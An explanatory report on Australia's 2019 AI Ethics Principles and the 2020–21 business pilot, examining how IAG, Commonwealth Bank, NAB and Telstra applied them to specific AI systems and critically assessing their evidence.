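# Australia's pilot of its AI Ethics Principles with businesses, 2019 to 2021

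## The eight principles of 2019 and how the pilot was set up

On 7 November 2019 the Australian Government published eight short, voluntary AI Ethics Principles on how organisations should design, develop and use artificial intelligence. That month its industry minister also announced that several companies would try out the principles on real AI systems. Six companies eventually did: National Australia Bank (NAB), Commonwealth Bank, the telecommunications company Telstra, Microsoft, the software firm Flamingo AI and the insurer Insurance Australia Group (IAG). The federal industry department ran the pilot, working with the companies through 2020, and released their case studies and a set of lessons in July 2021.

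The department was called the Department of Industry, Innovation and Science in 2019. By late 2020 it had become the Department of Industry, Science, Energy and Resources, and it is now the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Later documents, such as the Department of Finance's *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), tend to use the current name even when describing 2019, so readers can mistake one department for several.

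### From the draft to the final eight

The 2018–19 federal budget funded an AI ethics framework, according to Computerworld's *Banks, Telstra and Microsoft sign up for AI ethics 'trial'*. The department paid Data61, the digital arm of the national science agency CSIRO, to write a discussion paper, and released it on 5 April 2019. *Artificial Intelligence* (Dawson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2019) draws largely on cases in which automated systems had gone wrong or caused a dispute. In Houston, a school district used proprietary software to assess its teachers and fired some of them. The teachers' union went to court, and the district settled and stopped using the system. In Australia, researchers identified individuals in a health dataset that the government had published as de-identified.

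Dawson and colleagues drew eight "core principles" from such cases. An AI system must generate benefits greater than its costs, must not be designed to harm or deceive, and must comply with the law. The other five principles covered privacy, fairness, transparency, contestability (a person's ability to challenge what an algorithm has done) and accountability. The accompanying toolkit included suggestions such as auditable impact assessments, outside review, regular monitoring and ways for people to seek recourse.

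The department took written submissions until 31 May 2019. It asked, among other things, whether these were the right principles and whether a system built on them would meet the needs of an organisation's customers. CMO's *CBA, NAB, Telstra sign on for AI ethics principles trial* reported 130 written responses, while the department later wrote of "over 140". The lower figure dates from the time and matches the count of one respondent, Anna Johnston of Salinger Privacy (2019), who mentioned 129 submissions besides her own group's.

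CMO reported that most respondents liked the idea of principles but wanted a framework that could change over time, more on security, practical guidance on applying the principles, and some thought about extra regulation. The telecommunications industry body Communications Alliance went furthest on security. InnovationAus reported that it "strongly recommended" a separate security principle.

The final list also has eight entries, which hides how much the department changed. Net benefit, "do no harm" and legal compliance disappeared as separate principles. Wellbeing, human-centred values, and reliability and safety took their places. Privacy protection became "privacy protection and security", so Communications Alliance got half of what it had asked for. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, described the two lists as varying "slightly", but a comparison of the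 wording shows more than that:

- Seven of the eight draft principles contained the word "must". All eight final ones use "should".
- The draft weighed benefits against costs. The final wellbeing principle has no such test: AI systems should benefit individuals, society and the environment.
- In the draft, people had to be informed when an algorithm that affected them was in use, and they could challenge any algorithm that affected them. In the final text both provisions apply when the effect is *significant*.
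- The draft held people accountable for an algorithm's effects "even if the impacts are unintended". That phrase is gone, though the final principle adds human oversight.

Johnston, whose group had submitted a long critique of the draft's treatment of privacy law, thought the final version's approach to privacy was as simplistic and wrong as the draft's. She called the principles "motherhood statements" and complained that the department had never contacted her or her co-authors, although it described engaging with experts from business, academia and community groups. She overstated her case when she wrote that the principles came without explanatory material. Computerworld reported that a guide to applying them came out at the same time, and the phrase about data anonymisation that she ridiculed appears in the explanatory text under the privacy principle. Her main objection is harder to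 answer, because neither that principle nor its explanation covers when an organisation may use personal data to train an AI system. A bank or an insurer would face that question early in almost any project.

### What the principles ask for

The full text is in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019). In plain words:

1. Human, social and environmental wellbeing: AI should do people, society and the environment some good.
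2. Human-centred values: AI should respect human rights, diversity and people's freedom to decide for themselves.
3. Fairness: AI should be accessible to the people it serves and should not discriminate unfairly against anyone.
4. Privacy protection and security: organisations should respect privacy and keep data and systems secure.
5. Reliability and safety: an AI system should do dependably what its makers intended it to do.
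6. Transparency and explainability: people should be able to understand when AI is significantly affecting them, and to find out when they are dealing with one.
7. Contestability: people whom an AI system significantly affects should have a timely way to challenge its use or its results.
8. Accountability: the people responsible for each stage of a system's life should be identifiable and answerable for its outcomes, and humans should be able to oversee it.

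The department later revised some of this wording. The 2019 version, as Computerworld printed it, aimed to "ensure people know" when an AI system was significantly affecting them. By August 2021, when Commonwealth Bank's *Making AI fit for purpose* (2021) reproduced the principles, the aim was that people "can understand" this. The new wording sets a slightly lower standard for the organisation, since a person may be able to understand something that nobody has told them. At least one pilot company, IAG, assessed itself against the original wording.

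The principles are voluntary. An organisation breaks no law by ignoring them and gains no legal protection by following them. The government called them "aspirational", as Commonwealth Bank (2021) noted when it announced its part in the pilot. In *Businesses ready to test AI ethics principles*, Karen Andrews, then Minister for Industry, Science and Technology, described them as complementing existing obligations and regulations. Privacy, anti-discrimination and consumer law applied to AI systems before and after November 2019. After the legal compliance principle was removed, the text contained few reminders of those laws. The clearest is a sentence under fairness about complying with anti-discrimination law. The principles remained the government's guidance for industry until October 2025, when new guidance replaced them.

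### The condition of "significant impact"

Two of the eight principles depend on whether an AI system significantly affects a person. If it does not, the contestability principle and the first half of the transparency principle do not apply. An organisation that judges its system's effects to be minor can therefore set these provisions aside, as IAG did in its own assessment.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources did not specify how large an effect must be to count as significant under the contestability principle. It said the threshold "will depend on the context, impact and application" of the system, which is nearly circular, because whether an impact is significant then depends partly on the impact. The department gave no worked examples alongside this explanation and named nobody to settle doubtful cases. In practice the organisation that runs the system decides, and it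 has an interest in the answer, because a finding of significant impact calls for a complaints process and, where the system affects someone's rights, external review and human oversight.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources explained in its detailed text that, under the second half of the transparency principle, anyone dealing with an AI system should be able to learn that fact "regardless of the level of impact", and to get a reasonable disclosure about the system. For example, a company that uses a model to decide which customers get a particular text message may reasonably conclude that a purely informational message has no significant effect on anyone. It then needs no special process for challenging the message. But a customer who asks whether an AI system was behind it should still be able to get an answer.

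This provision is modest, since it concerns what people can find out and an organisation could satisfy it without announcing anything in advance. It also covers only systems that are "engaging with" a person. That plainly includes a chatbot, but arguably not a model that scores customers in the background without ever showing them the scores. On that reading, if the model's effects are also minor, neither half of the principle would cover it. The provision still matters for interpreting the pilot, because a company could not set aside the whole transparency principle by showing that its system had little effect on people.

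### The companies, the aim and the method

Andrews named five companies in November 2019: NAB, Commonwealth Bank, Telstra, Microsoft and Flamingo AI. She said they had "signed up", so they were volunteers. All were very large businesses except Flamingo AI, which made AI assistant software. Its founder, Catriona Wallace, was already taking part in the government's work on AI ethics. The principles were meant for governments as well as businesses, but no government agency took part.

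IAG later joined the businesses testing the principles, announcing this on 30 November 2020. *An AI Action Plan for all Australians* (2020), a discussion paper from the Department of Industry, Science, Energy and Resources from around the same time, also includes IAG in its list of six organisations.

The minister's stated aim was to make sure that the principles "deliver practical benefits and translate into real world solutions". The department's 2020 paper explained more usefully that feedback from the companies was informing guidance to help other organisations apply the principles. *AI Principles to Practice* (2022), from the think tank CEDA (the Committee for Economic Development of Australia), similarly gave the purpose as collecting practical lessons and understanding the difficulties of implementation. By all these accounts, the pilot tested whether companies could use the principles.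 It was not designed to certify that any particular bank's or insurer's AI was ethical, and a company's participation is no evidence that it was. This is easy to forget because the minister and the press freely used the words "trial" and "test".

Each company chose a system of its own and assessed it itself. *Predictive Total Loss*, a paper for the actuarial profession by IAG employees Dolman, Sakai and You (2021), gives the best account of how this worked. The three took one of the insurer's existing AI projects, went through the eight principles in order, and wrote a short response to each. This supplemented the ethics process that IAG already applied to its AI projects. Commonwealth Bank contributed its experience with Bill Sense, a feature of its banking app that helps customers plan for regular payments. Telstra applied the principles to two of its AI systems and prepared its own case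 study, according to IBRS's *Case Studies in AI Ethics*.

The department published no common test protocol, no criteria for choosing the companies or their systems, and no shared standard for meeting a principle. The results are therefore not strictly comparable across companies, and readers can't tell whether a company picked a typical system or one it expected to do well. A company choosing one project for a public case study would have had good reason to pick a safe one, but this is an inference from the incentives, and nobody has documented it.

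### The dates

Accounts of the pilot disagree about when it took place, mostly because they date different parts of it. CEDA wrote of the "2019" pilots, which fits the announcement. Commonwealth Bank described six organisations working with the government "since 2019", which is imprecise because IAG was not among the five that the minister named that year. The department's paper of late 2020 describes the six companies as piloting the principles "in recent months". IAG, in Gradient Institute's *IAG sponsors 2nd edition of Responsible AI Index*, dated its part to 2020–21. But IAG's November 2020 release stated that it had evaluated its system against the principles before putting it into use, so at least some of its assessment dates from 2020. The most accurate short description is that the government announced the pilot in 2019, the companies carried it out mainly in 2020, and the department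 reported on it in July 2021.

The body of CEDA's 2022 report wrongly gives June 2021 as the release date of the principles, although its executive summary dates the government's announcement of the framework to 2019. CEDA reproduced the revised wording of the transparency principle, so it may have mistaken the date of a web page update for the date of first publication. The error matters because it puts the principles after the work that tested them. IBRS wrongly named CSIRO as the organiser of the pilot. The department ran the pilot, and CSIRO's Data61 wrote the April 2019 discussion paper.

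## How the insurer IAG tested its write-off prediction model

In the pilot, IAG tested a model that predicts, as soon as a customer lodges a claim for a damaged car, whether the insurer will write the car off. Insurers write off a car as a "total loss" when repairs would cost more than the car is worth. A 2021 paper by Dolman and colleagues covers the engineering and the ethics together, so a reader can trace an ethical judgement to a setting in the software.

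### The problem and the model

Before the project, a total loss claim took about 15 days on average from lodgement to finalisation, and much of that time was spent establishing that the car was a total loss. The car went to a repairer and waited for an assessor, who might have to remove panels before recommending repair or write-off. IAG could dispute the recommendation, which sometimes meant waiting for another assessment. Occasionally a repairer found more damage partway through the repair, and the car was then written off.

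Meanwhile, the customer didn't know whether to look for another car. IAG's chief analytics officer, Bora Arslan, said in a talk that the company provided a rental car for only two weeks and that customers often waited much longer for an answer (iTnews, *IAG pushes AI to predict costly car repairs*). IAG's customer research found that people wanted earlier warning and more progress updates. Deductions for registration and for the excess, the part of a claim that the customer pays, also surprised them.

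To warn people early, IAG needed a prediction that used only the information it had when a claim was lodged. This included structured data, such as the car's age, the sum insured and the damaged areas, and a free-text description of the accident, usually typed by a call-centre consultant. The team had to exclude later information from the training data, such as assessors' records of the damage. These records were more accurate than customers' reports, but they would not be available when the model made its predictions.

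The team corrected common spelling mistakes in the descriptions, merged some synonyms and reduced words to a base form, so that "crashed" and "crashing" counted as one word. It then used TF-IDF to turn each description into numbers. This method usually multiplies the number of times a word occurs in a description by log(N/n), where N is the number of descriptions and n is the number that contain the word. Rare words therefore get a high weight, and a word found in every description gets a weight of zero. The team also tried two neural-network methods, Word2Vec and BERT. Both did worse, mainly because IAG had too few claims to tune them properly.

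IAG chose gradient boosting to predict write-offs. This method builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. The model reached an AUC ("area under the curve") of 0.937. According to Google's *Classification*, AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. For a random pair of one written-off car and one repaired car, IAG's model would give the written-off car the higher score about 94% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

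### The message and its threshold

A model can rank claims well and still give many false warnings, especially when write-offs are uncommon. Suppose one claim in ten ends in a write-off, and a model catches 80% of the write-offs but wrongly flags 5% of the repairable cars. Out of 1,000 claims, it would flag 80 write-offs and 45 repairable cars, so more than a third of its warnings would be wrong. Dolman and colleagues did not publish the real share of write-offs, but they recognised that their model's errors limited what they could use it for, and they ruled out letting it decide a claim.

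When the model predicted that a claim was likely to end in a write-off, IAG texted the customer the following day, according to its November 2020 release. The message said the car might be a total loss and directed the customer to a website that explained what would happen next. An assessor still decided whether to write off the car. IAG's designers tested the message on real customers and revised it until people understood it correctly, and the legal team reviewed the wording.

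The model gives each claim a score between 0 and 1, and IAG had to choose the decision threshold, the score above which it sends the customer a message. A higher threshold makes the warnings more reliable but means that more customers with real write-offs get none. Dolman and colleagues considered false positives the greater concern. They did not spell out the harm, but a customer warned by mistake might start shopping for a new car, or even buy one, while the old one is being repaired. A customer whose write-off the model missed went through the claim without an early warning, as all customers had before the model was introduced.

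IAG therefore started with a threshold of 0.85, which gave a precision of 0.9, meaning that nine in ten of the customers it warned would have their car written off. If the scores behave like true probabilities, a threshold of 0.85 makes sense when a wrong message does nearly six times as much harm as a right one does good (0.85 divided by 0.15 is about 5.7). IAG relied on a qualitative judgement and published no such calculation. It planned to revisit the threshold as it learned more about the effect of wrong messages.

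About 5,000 people had received the message by the time of the paper. At a precision of 0.9, about 500 of them would have been warned about a car that turned out to be repairable. This is an estimate, because Dolman and colleagues did not report a measured precision for the messages sent. They also did not report recall, the share of all write-offs that the model identified, so nobody outside IAG can tell how many customers missed a warning because of the strict threshold.

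In its November 2020 release, IAG loosely described the main figure as "more than 90% accuracy". Accuracy normally means the share of *all* predictions that are right, including correct predictions that a car can be repaired. If one claim in ten were a write-off, a program that never predicted one would be 90% accurate but useless. The precision of 0.9 is more informative for a customer who has just received the message.

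### The trial and what followed

IAG first ran a small A/B test, comparing customers in the new process with a randomly chosen control group. It measured the Net Promoter Score (NPS), a common gauge of customer loyalty. *Interval Estimation for the 'Net Promoter Score'* (Rocks, 2016) describes how the score comes from a single question, which asks customers how likely they are, from 0 to 10, to recommend the company. Those who answer 9 or 10 are promoters, and those who answer 0 to 6 are detractors. The score is the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors, so it runs from −100 to +100.

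Dolman and colleagues reported an average gain of around 10 points in a sample of 200 and found no material issues. They said the result exceeded their expectations, and IAG then fully deployed the model.

The gain is weaker evidence than it sounds, because NPS is a very noisy measure. Each promoter counts as +100, each detractor as −100 and everyone else as 0. Rocks gives the variance of one customer's score, as a proportion, as

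p(promoter) + p(detractor) − (p(promoter) − p(detractor))²

The paper doesn't include the split of ratings or a confidence interval. As an illustration, if 50% were promoters and 20% detractors, the variance would be 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.3² = 0.61, and the standard deviation, its square root, would be about 78 points. These shares are fairly typical, since Rocks found an average variance of 0.59 in survey data on 236 companies.

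If "200" means 100 customers in each group, the standard error of the difference between the groups is about 11 points, and a measured gain of 10 would have a 95% confidence interval from roughly −12 to +32. If it means 200 in each group, the standard error is about 8 points and the interval runs from about −5 to +25. Either way, the message could have had no effect on the score or lowered it slightly. IAG would have needed around 470 customers per group for a 10-point gain to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. The message may still have helped, since people probably do prefer an early warning. The test was a sensible way to look for serious problems before a wider launch, but it was too small to measure the benefit precisely.

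Ambiata's *Case Study*, a marketing document from the IAG subsidiary that supplied the software platform, credits double-digit rises in NPS to both better communication and growing automation of the claims process. IAG had introduced that automation alongside the message. Customers could now supply their details online as soon as the assessor declared a total loss, then receive an automatic offer and payment. A randomised test can separate the two effects if both groups get the same automation, but Dolman and colleagues did not say whether both groups did.

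Shortly after launch, IAG's monitoring detected a small decline in the model's performance, and the team adjusted the threshold slightly to restore the precision it wanted. This was a quick and sensible fix, but it didn't make the model better at telling write-offs from repairs. The team presumably chose a stricter threshold, which keeps the warnings reliable by sending fewer of them. Still, this is the paper's clearest example of an ethical commitment affecting practice, because IAG had decided in advance which error mattered more, had a measure for it, and noticed when that measure changed.

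The complaints record is weaker evidence. Dolman and colleagues reported no significant complaints about false positives, and IAG later said the same after about 20,000 customers had received communications. If the model's precision had not changed, about 2,000 of those customers would have been warned wrongly. The lack of significant complaints suggests that wrong warnings seldom caused serious trouble, which is plausible because they only raised a possibility. But customers who got their cars back had little reason to complain, even if they had worried for a fortnight. A short survey of the wrongly warned customers would have been much more informative, but IAG reported none.

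IAG's figures for the time saved also vary. Dolman and colleagues put the old average at about 15 days. According to the November 2020 release, IAG had cut processing "from over three weeks to just a few days", and IAG repeated this in its publicity for a 2021 survey of responsible AI. Between those two statements, Day (2021) gave the starting point as two and a half weeks in *How was IAG able to settle a claim in just 24 minutes?*, an interview with Hannah Sakai, one of the Dolman paper's three co-authors. IAG may have been measuring different stages or different sets of claims, but it didn't explain the difference. The 15-day figure is the safest because it comes with a definition. Most of the saving probably came from the automation, since sending a text message doesn't make an assessor arrive sooner.

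### IAG's answers to the principles

Four of IAG's eight answers mostly describe routine good management. On wellbeing, the team recorded at the outset that it aimed to benefit customers, "with no other conflicting objectives", while noting that IAG might also save money and keep more policyholders. On human-centred values, the team pointed to its design process and the system's limited power. On reliability, it described the staged testing and the monitoring. On accountability, it named a business owner who must sign off any material update after a new review under IAG's own ethics framework.

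IAG gave a fuller answer on fairness, but with less evidence to support it. It asked who might be harmed, how badly, and how the harm would be spread across the population, and chose the high threshold as a result. It also reviewed the expected effects on vulnerable and protected groups and found no material concerns. But it published no error rates by group. These would be worth checking, if only because the model relies partly on a written description of the accident and so might work less well for customers who struggle to describe one in English.

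On privacy, IAG answered that the model used only data that customers had provided when they bought the policy or made the claim, and that customers would reasonably expect an insurer to use it to handle claims. That is a fair answer for people making claims today, but it is less complete for the past customers whose claims trained the model. Anna Johnston of Salinger Privacy had found the same gap in the privacy principle itself. IAG's answer also seems inconsistent with Arslan's conference talk. iTnews reported him as saying that IAG looked at dialogues between customers and its agents and at "a lot of additional reports", using language technology from an undisclosed vendor. He may have been describing an earlier or broader version of the project.

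### Transparency for a low-impact system

IAG found that the system did not significantly affect people, because it gave them information and made no material decision. Dolman and colleagues therefore concluded that contestability "didn't need rigorous consideration" and that the model need not be transparent or explainable. They prioritised accuracy instead.

The finding is defensible, though parts of IAG's own account weaken it slightly. The same paper describes the project as dramatically improving outcomes for customers, and the team was worried enough about sending wrong messages that it gave up sending many correct ones. But a customer who ignored the message lost nothing, and the assessor's decision did not depend on it. Customers therefore had little to contest, and insurance regulation already gave them internal and external dispute schemes for complaints about their claims.

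Transparency is harder to set aside, because the Department of Industry, Science and Resources wanted people to be able to find out about an AI system that engages with them, however small its impact. The 2019 wording that IAG quoted in its assessment doesn't make this provision depend on impact either. IAG's model triggered a personal message, so it did more than score customers in the background.

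IAG replied that, in a world of information overload, it would be inappropriate to notify every customer in advance about "benign systems like this", and that anyone who wanted to query the message or complain could use the standard channels. The principle doesn't require companies to notify every customer in advance. The standard channels come closer to what it does require, because IAG's systems recorded each decision to send a message and the reasons for it, so staff could in theory have told a customer who asked that a model was involved. Dolman and colleagues did not say whether staff knew to do this, or whether the message or the website mentioned AI. IAG could easily have resolved this by adding a sentence to its website.

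IAG's preference for accuracy over explainability is also hard to judge, because the team published an AUC only for the model it chose. It had also tried generalised linear models, which actuaries use routinely and can read far more easily than hundreds of boosted trees. If the simpler models were nearly as good, IAG gained very little by giving up explainability. However, Sakai said in her interview with Day that IAG always aimed for transparency about how it calculated its predictions, so that it could produce the documentation if questions arose. This is compatible with preferring accuracy if she meant records of how the system worked, which are useful to an auditor but don't tell a customer why the model flagged their car.

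Similar wording has since entered Australian law. From 10 December 2026, organisations must disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. According to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Automated decision making*, this applies only where the decision could reasonably be expected to "significantly affect" someone's rights or interests. In May 2026, the national privacy regulator, the OAIC, was still seeking views on guidance about the duty, including the meaning of that phrase, through its *ADM Issues Paper* (2026).

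IAG's finding also applies only to the text message. Dolman and colleagues mentioned prototypes that would use the same predictions inside the claims operation. According to the November 2020 release, combining AI and automation removed the need to tow a car to a repairer before assessment, and IAG planned to extend the method to predict who was liable for an accident. IAG could not reuse its answers on transparency and contestability for a model that helps decide where a car goes or who was at fault, because such a model does more than inform people.

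## What the banks and technology companies tested, and the lessons published in 2021

Much less is publicly known about the other companies' tests than about IAG's, and most of it comes from trade press reports of the case studies and the companies' own statements. Commonwealth Bank tested a feature that forecasts bills, NAB tested an identity check provided by a supplier, and Telstra, in effect, tested how it buys AI.

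### Commonwealth Bank's bill forecasts

Bill Sense finds patterns in a customer's regular payments, then predicts when the next bills will arrive and how large they will be. The banking app shows customers how much money they will need for each month's bills. Commonwealth Bank said customers could plan up to 12 months ahead. In ZDNet's *CBA turns focus on applying responsible AI following national ethics framework pilot*, the bank's chief decision scientist, Dan Jermyn, said the system used 20 machine learning models to process 16 billion transactions.

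Jermyn said the bank had considered the feature under each of the eight principles, from the first idea to customer feedback. Its published answers are most specific on privacy and fairness. According to Finextra's *CBA puts AI ethics at centre of Bill Sense*, the bank does not share information with billers or get any from them. An electricity company therefore can't learn from Bill Sense whether a customer is short of money.

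On fairness, the bank said that the feature works the same way for every user, whatever their personal or financial characteristics, and that this reduces the likelihood of bias. That argument is weak, because software that treats all customers identically can still serve some of them badly. Someone who pays off an electricity bill in pieces, as casual shifts come in, is much harder to forecast, and has more to lose from a wrong answer, than someone who pays the same rent and phone bill on the same day each month.

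The bank's modellers could find such a problem with an internal "ethical AI service", which they use to extract explanations of a model's outcomes and look for disparities between groups of customers. This tool is probably more useful than any written answer on fairness, because staff can also use it on other models. But the bank's public accounts don't mention any disparities the tool found or say how often Bill Sense gets a bill wrong.

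They also don't mention any changes the bank made because of the principles. Jermyn told ZDNet that the principles "sat really neatly" with controls the bank already had. In November 2019, Paul Shetler, a former head of the government's Digital Transformation Office, had dismissed the principles as a PR exercise that wouldn't change what companies did, InnovationAus reported. Commonwealth Bank's account offers little evidence against his claim.

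The bank could also have tested a harder case, its Customer Engagement Engine, which personalises how the bank communicates with customers and used 400 models at the time. That system raises more awkward questions than a forecast of a customer's own bills, such as whether the messages it selects might steer people towards credit they can't afford.

CommBank's later policy includes six AI principles of its own. *How can companies build trust in AI?* lists them and names the Australian principles as one influence, alongside the bank's code of conduct and the OECD's AI principles. The six include fairness, transparency and accountability, but not contestability as a separate principle.

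### NAB's face matching

NAB tested software from OCR Labs, a Sydney supplier, that lets people prove their identity with a phone. Customers photograph an identity document, then take still images and video of their face, which the software compares with the document. iTnews' *NAB pilots facial recognition for identity verification* reported that the bank's need for new identity checks had grown dramatically during the pandemic, and that NAB completed the proof of concept in December 2020.

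The most visible work was on human oversight and privacy. NAB chose not to fully automate the process, so when the software could not verify someone, the request went to a banker instead of being rejected. The bank monitored each request and reviewed results with OCR Labs. It also said it can prevent suppliers from using customers' images for anything except the original purpose.

NAB merged its processes for data ethics and AI ethics, prepared ways to monitor AI systems once they were in use, and gave staff a way to raise ethical questions. These changes built on an existing data ethics framework, which NAB dates to 2019 in its foreword to the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Human Rights Impact Assessment Tool* (2023), which the bank helped to develop.

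The iTnews account does not include error rates, the number of customers tested or the number of people the software passed to a banker.

### Was it "a fairly low-risk use of AI"?

NAB's case study gave the system this label because the system compares images with documents that customers provide. That reason describes the task but leaves out what happens to people when the software makes a mistake.

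Still, there is a good case for part of the label. *Facial recognition technology* (2022), by researchers at the University of Technology Sydney, distinguishes verification, which checks a face against one record, from identification, which searches for a face among many. NAB used verification, which has become very accurate when the images are clear, and its customers knew that it was happening. The Human Rights Commission had published a critical report on facial recognition in May 2021, shortly before the case studies appeared. Biometric Update's *Australian HRC calls for partial facial recognition moratorium new AI oversight* summarised the commission's three main concerns as surveillance, profiling and errors that affect some groups more than others. The first two have little to do with a person photographing their own face to open a bank account.

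Systems of this kind can make more errors for some groups than for others. The US General Services Administration later tested five commercial products that match a selfie to an identity document, using about 4,000 people. Nextgov's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) reported preliminary results in which two products performed equitably and another wrongly rejected Black participants more often. OCR Labs was not among the suppliers linked to the study, so the results are not evidence against its software. But a bank can't rely on the general accuracy of face matching and needs figures for the product it is buying.

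NAB's best reply is that a banker takes over when the software can't verify a customer. Suppose the software fails to recognise 2% of genuine customers in one group and 6% in another. If the bank rejected everyone the software couldn't verify, people in the second group would be three times as likely to be locked out. When a banker takes over, those customers have to wait instead, which is still unfair to the second group but far less harmful. The Australian Human Rights Commission gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision with a significant effect, and NAB's software could not refuse anyone on its own.

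Referral to a banker is much less help with the opposite error, when the software accepts an impostor, because the bank referred only the requests that the software could not verify. The monitoring might have caught some of these cases. The victim, whose identity had been stolen, may never have dealt with NAB and could not have complained at the time.

UTS noted that biometric templates used for automated verification count as sensitive information under the Privacy Act, which gives them the strictest protection. Limiting how a supplier uses images does not stop someone from stealing them. In April 2023, security researchers reported a flaw at OCR Labs that they said had exposed credentials of Australian financial institutions. According to Biometric Update's *OCR Labs denies breach report details, patches vulnerability*, the company fixed the flaw, denied that any data had leaked and said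 that no personal information had been accessible.

"Fairly low-risk" is therefore a reasonable description of NAB's system, which had a person backing up the software, but it would be a poor description of the same software set to reject people automatically. Even for NAB's system, readers must take the label on trust because the bank published no accuracy figures. Santow, Farthing and Perry (2023), in *Improving governance and training for the use of facial verification technology*, recommended regular public reporting on accuracy, real choice for users and timely ways to correct mistakes for a similar system run by the New South Wales government.

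NAB (2025) announced in August 2025 that new customers opening an account or product online would have to scan an identity document and take a selfie for a face check, starting with selected products that September. The main purpose had shifted from convenience during the pandemic to stopping identity fraud, so false acceptances matter more than before. In a Q&A published the same day, NAB (2025) said that a specialist team reviews applications with suspect documents, and that people who can't or don't want to use the process can visit a branch or, in some cases, phone. NAB had also worked with Accessibility Australia on the design.

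These safeguards resemble those of 2020, but NAB did not credit the AI Ethics Principles for them. It also did not publish error rates or explain what happens to an honest customer whose face fails to match.

### Telstra's rules for buying AI

The public accounts of Telstra's part in the pilot mostly describe how the company changed its rules, and they don't identify the two AI systems it tested. The pilot seems to have affected Telstra's rules more than either bank's.

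According to iTnews' *Telstra creates standards to govern AI buying, use*, the pilot helped Telstra set minimum standards for suppliers. The company would ask them how they had built a system, what data they had trained it on, and whether anyone regularly assessed it for bias. Telstra then wrote these standards into a responsible AI policy covering systems it buys, builds, uses or sells.

Most of this work concerned the principle of accountability. The pilot helped Telstra identify one person as ultimately accountable for each decision to buy, deploy or resell another company's AI system. This is useful in a large firm, where the team that wants a system, the team that installs it and the supplier can each assume that someone else has checked it. Telstra also widened the remit of an existing risk council, so that a cross-functional body had to approve any AI system that informed decisions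 with significant effects on people.

Shetler's prediction looks too strong here, since a new policy with named people and an approval step changes what a company does. But the public record doesn't show how many systems the council turned down, whether any supplier failed the questions, or whether customers noticed a difference.

It is also unclear how much of this came from the pilot. *Lighthouse Case Study* (2024), from the Human Technology Institute at UTS, dates the AI register and the council's review of high-impact systems to 2019. If that is right, both existed before most of the pilot's work took place. Telstra may have started with a narrower process in 2019 and extended it later, which would fit both accounts, but neither describes this. The institute also wrote that Telstra "co-developed" the AI Ethics Principles with the government. This overstates Telstra's role, since the company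 signed up to test a finished list.

By 2024, the council met fortnightly and included experts in law, privacy, cyber security, digital inclusion and other fields. It could approve a proposal, recommend changes or pass it up to a council of executives. But Telstra was still looking for a better way to handle AI it bought, including AI components inside larger software packages. This was the problem it had set out to solve in the pilot. A list of questions for suppliers works well when a company buys something labelled as AI, but less well when a supplier adds an AI feature to software the company already uses.

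The Human Technology Institute's *Lighthouse Case Study* (2026) reports that Telstra replaced the council with an AI Risk Oversight Council, which meets weekly and leaves privacy and security questions to the teams that already handle them. The AI policy is now about two pages long and sets separate duties for users, owners and developers. Like the previous version, it opens with principles aligned with the government's.

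Telstra has also had to decide what counts as a significant impact, which the department never defined. Staff proposing a system answer yes-or-no questions in plain English, and their answers classify it as high-impact or low-impact. Telstra dropped a "medium" category because it caused confusion. The new council reviews every high-impact system, and a risk team checks the low-impact entries each month. Chris Dolman, apparently the lead author of the IAG paper and now Telstra's data and AI risk and ethics principal, said people can answer confidently only if the questions are simple and non-technical.

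### Microsoft and Flamingo AI

The department has moved the case studies to the National Library's Trove archive, but a search found no accessible case study from Microsoft or Flamingo AI there or elsewhere. The closest account is in ZDNet's *Australia's digital minister avoiding legislating AI ethics and will remain voluntary framework*, where Belinda Dennett, Microsoft Australia's corporate affairs director, said that Microsoft had set up an internal governance structure to standardise its requirements, training and practices for responsible AI. She did not name any system that Microsoft had tested.

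The lack of accounts from Microsoft and Flamingo AI matters more than a missing account from another bank would, because both companies make AI products for other organisations. NAB and Telstra mostly described AI from the buyer's side. Without the developers' accounts, outsiders can't see the evidence behind the department's lessons about selling AI.

### The joint lessons

In August 2021, Commonwealth Bank summarised the lessons the department drew from the pilot as a whole. The companies agreed that pressure for ethical AI would grow from the public, governments and regulators. The first of the more practical lessons concerns the relationship between buyers and developers.

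Companies remain accountable for the AI systems they buy, so a bank still answers to a customer whom its face-matching system fails. The companies said they relied on their own checks and on information from suppliers about how a model makes decisions, what data it was trained on and where it works badly. But suppliers know far more about the system than buyers do and want to make a sale, so a careful buyer would also test the system on its own customers.

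Developers found it hard to manage the ethical effects of a system once someone else was running it. In NAB's case, OCR Labs could improve its matching software, but NAB decided to send failed matches to a banker. Another customer could buy the same product and reject anyone whose match failed. A developer can respond with instructions, contract terms or restrictive default settings, though each may make the product harder to sell.

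If a system doesn't suit the buyer's purpose, the buyer and supplier should consider changing it. This is sensible, but easier for large buyers such as Telstra or NAB, because a supplier will probably listen to them. A small business buying a standard product can usually only accept it as it is or decide not to buy it, and sometimes not buying it is the right choice.

**Staff need training.** The department wanted businesses to raise awareness of AI ethics and explain its benefits to the company and its customers. Telstra's later experience suggests that explaining the benefits may not be enough. The Human Technology Institute reported that more than 18,000 employees completed the training after Telstra made it a condition of getting Microsoft's Copilot assistant, though that figure doesn't measure what they learned.

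The department advised businesses to include AI in their existing risk assessments and data governance, which already have staff, budgets and authority. The drawback is duplication. Telstra's AI council repeated questions that the privacy and security teams had already asked, so the company kept a separate body only for the risks specific to AI. That seems a better rule than putting everything in one place.

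**Fairness is hard to judge and measure.** Suppose, for example, that a bank's model flags customers who are likely to miss a payment. In group A, 200 of 1,000 customers will miss one, and in group B, 100 of 1,000 will. In both groups, the model flags 80% of those customers, and 90% of its flags are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will miss a payment | 200 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 160 | 80 |
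| Wrongly flagged | about 18 | about 9 |
| Will pay on time | 800 | 900 |
| Share of on-time payers wrongly flagged | 2.2% | 1.0% |

The model is equally precise for both groups, yet a reliable payer in group A is more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged. As long as the groups miss payments at different rates, the bank can't equalise all of these measures unless the model makes no mistakes. The bank has to choose which measure matters more, and the fairness principle doesn't help it choose.

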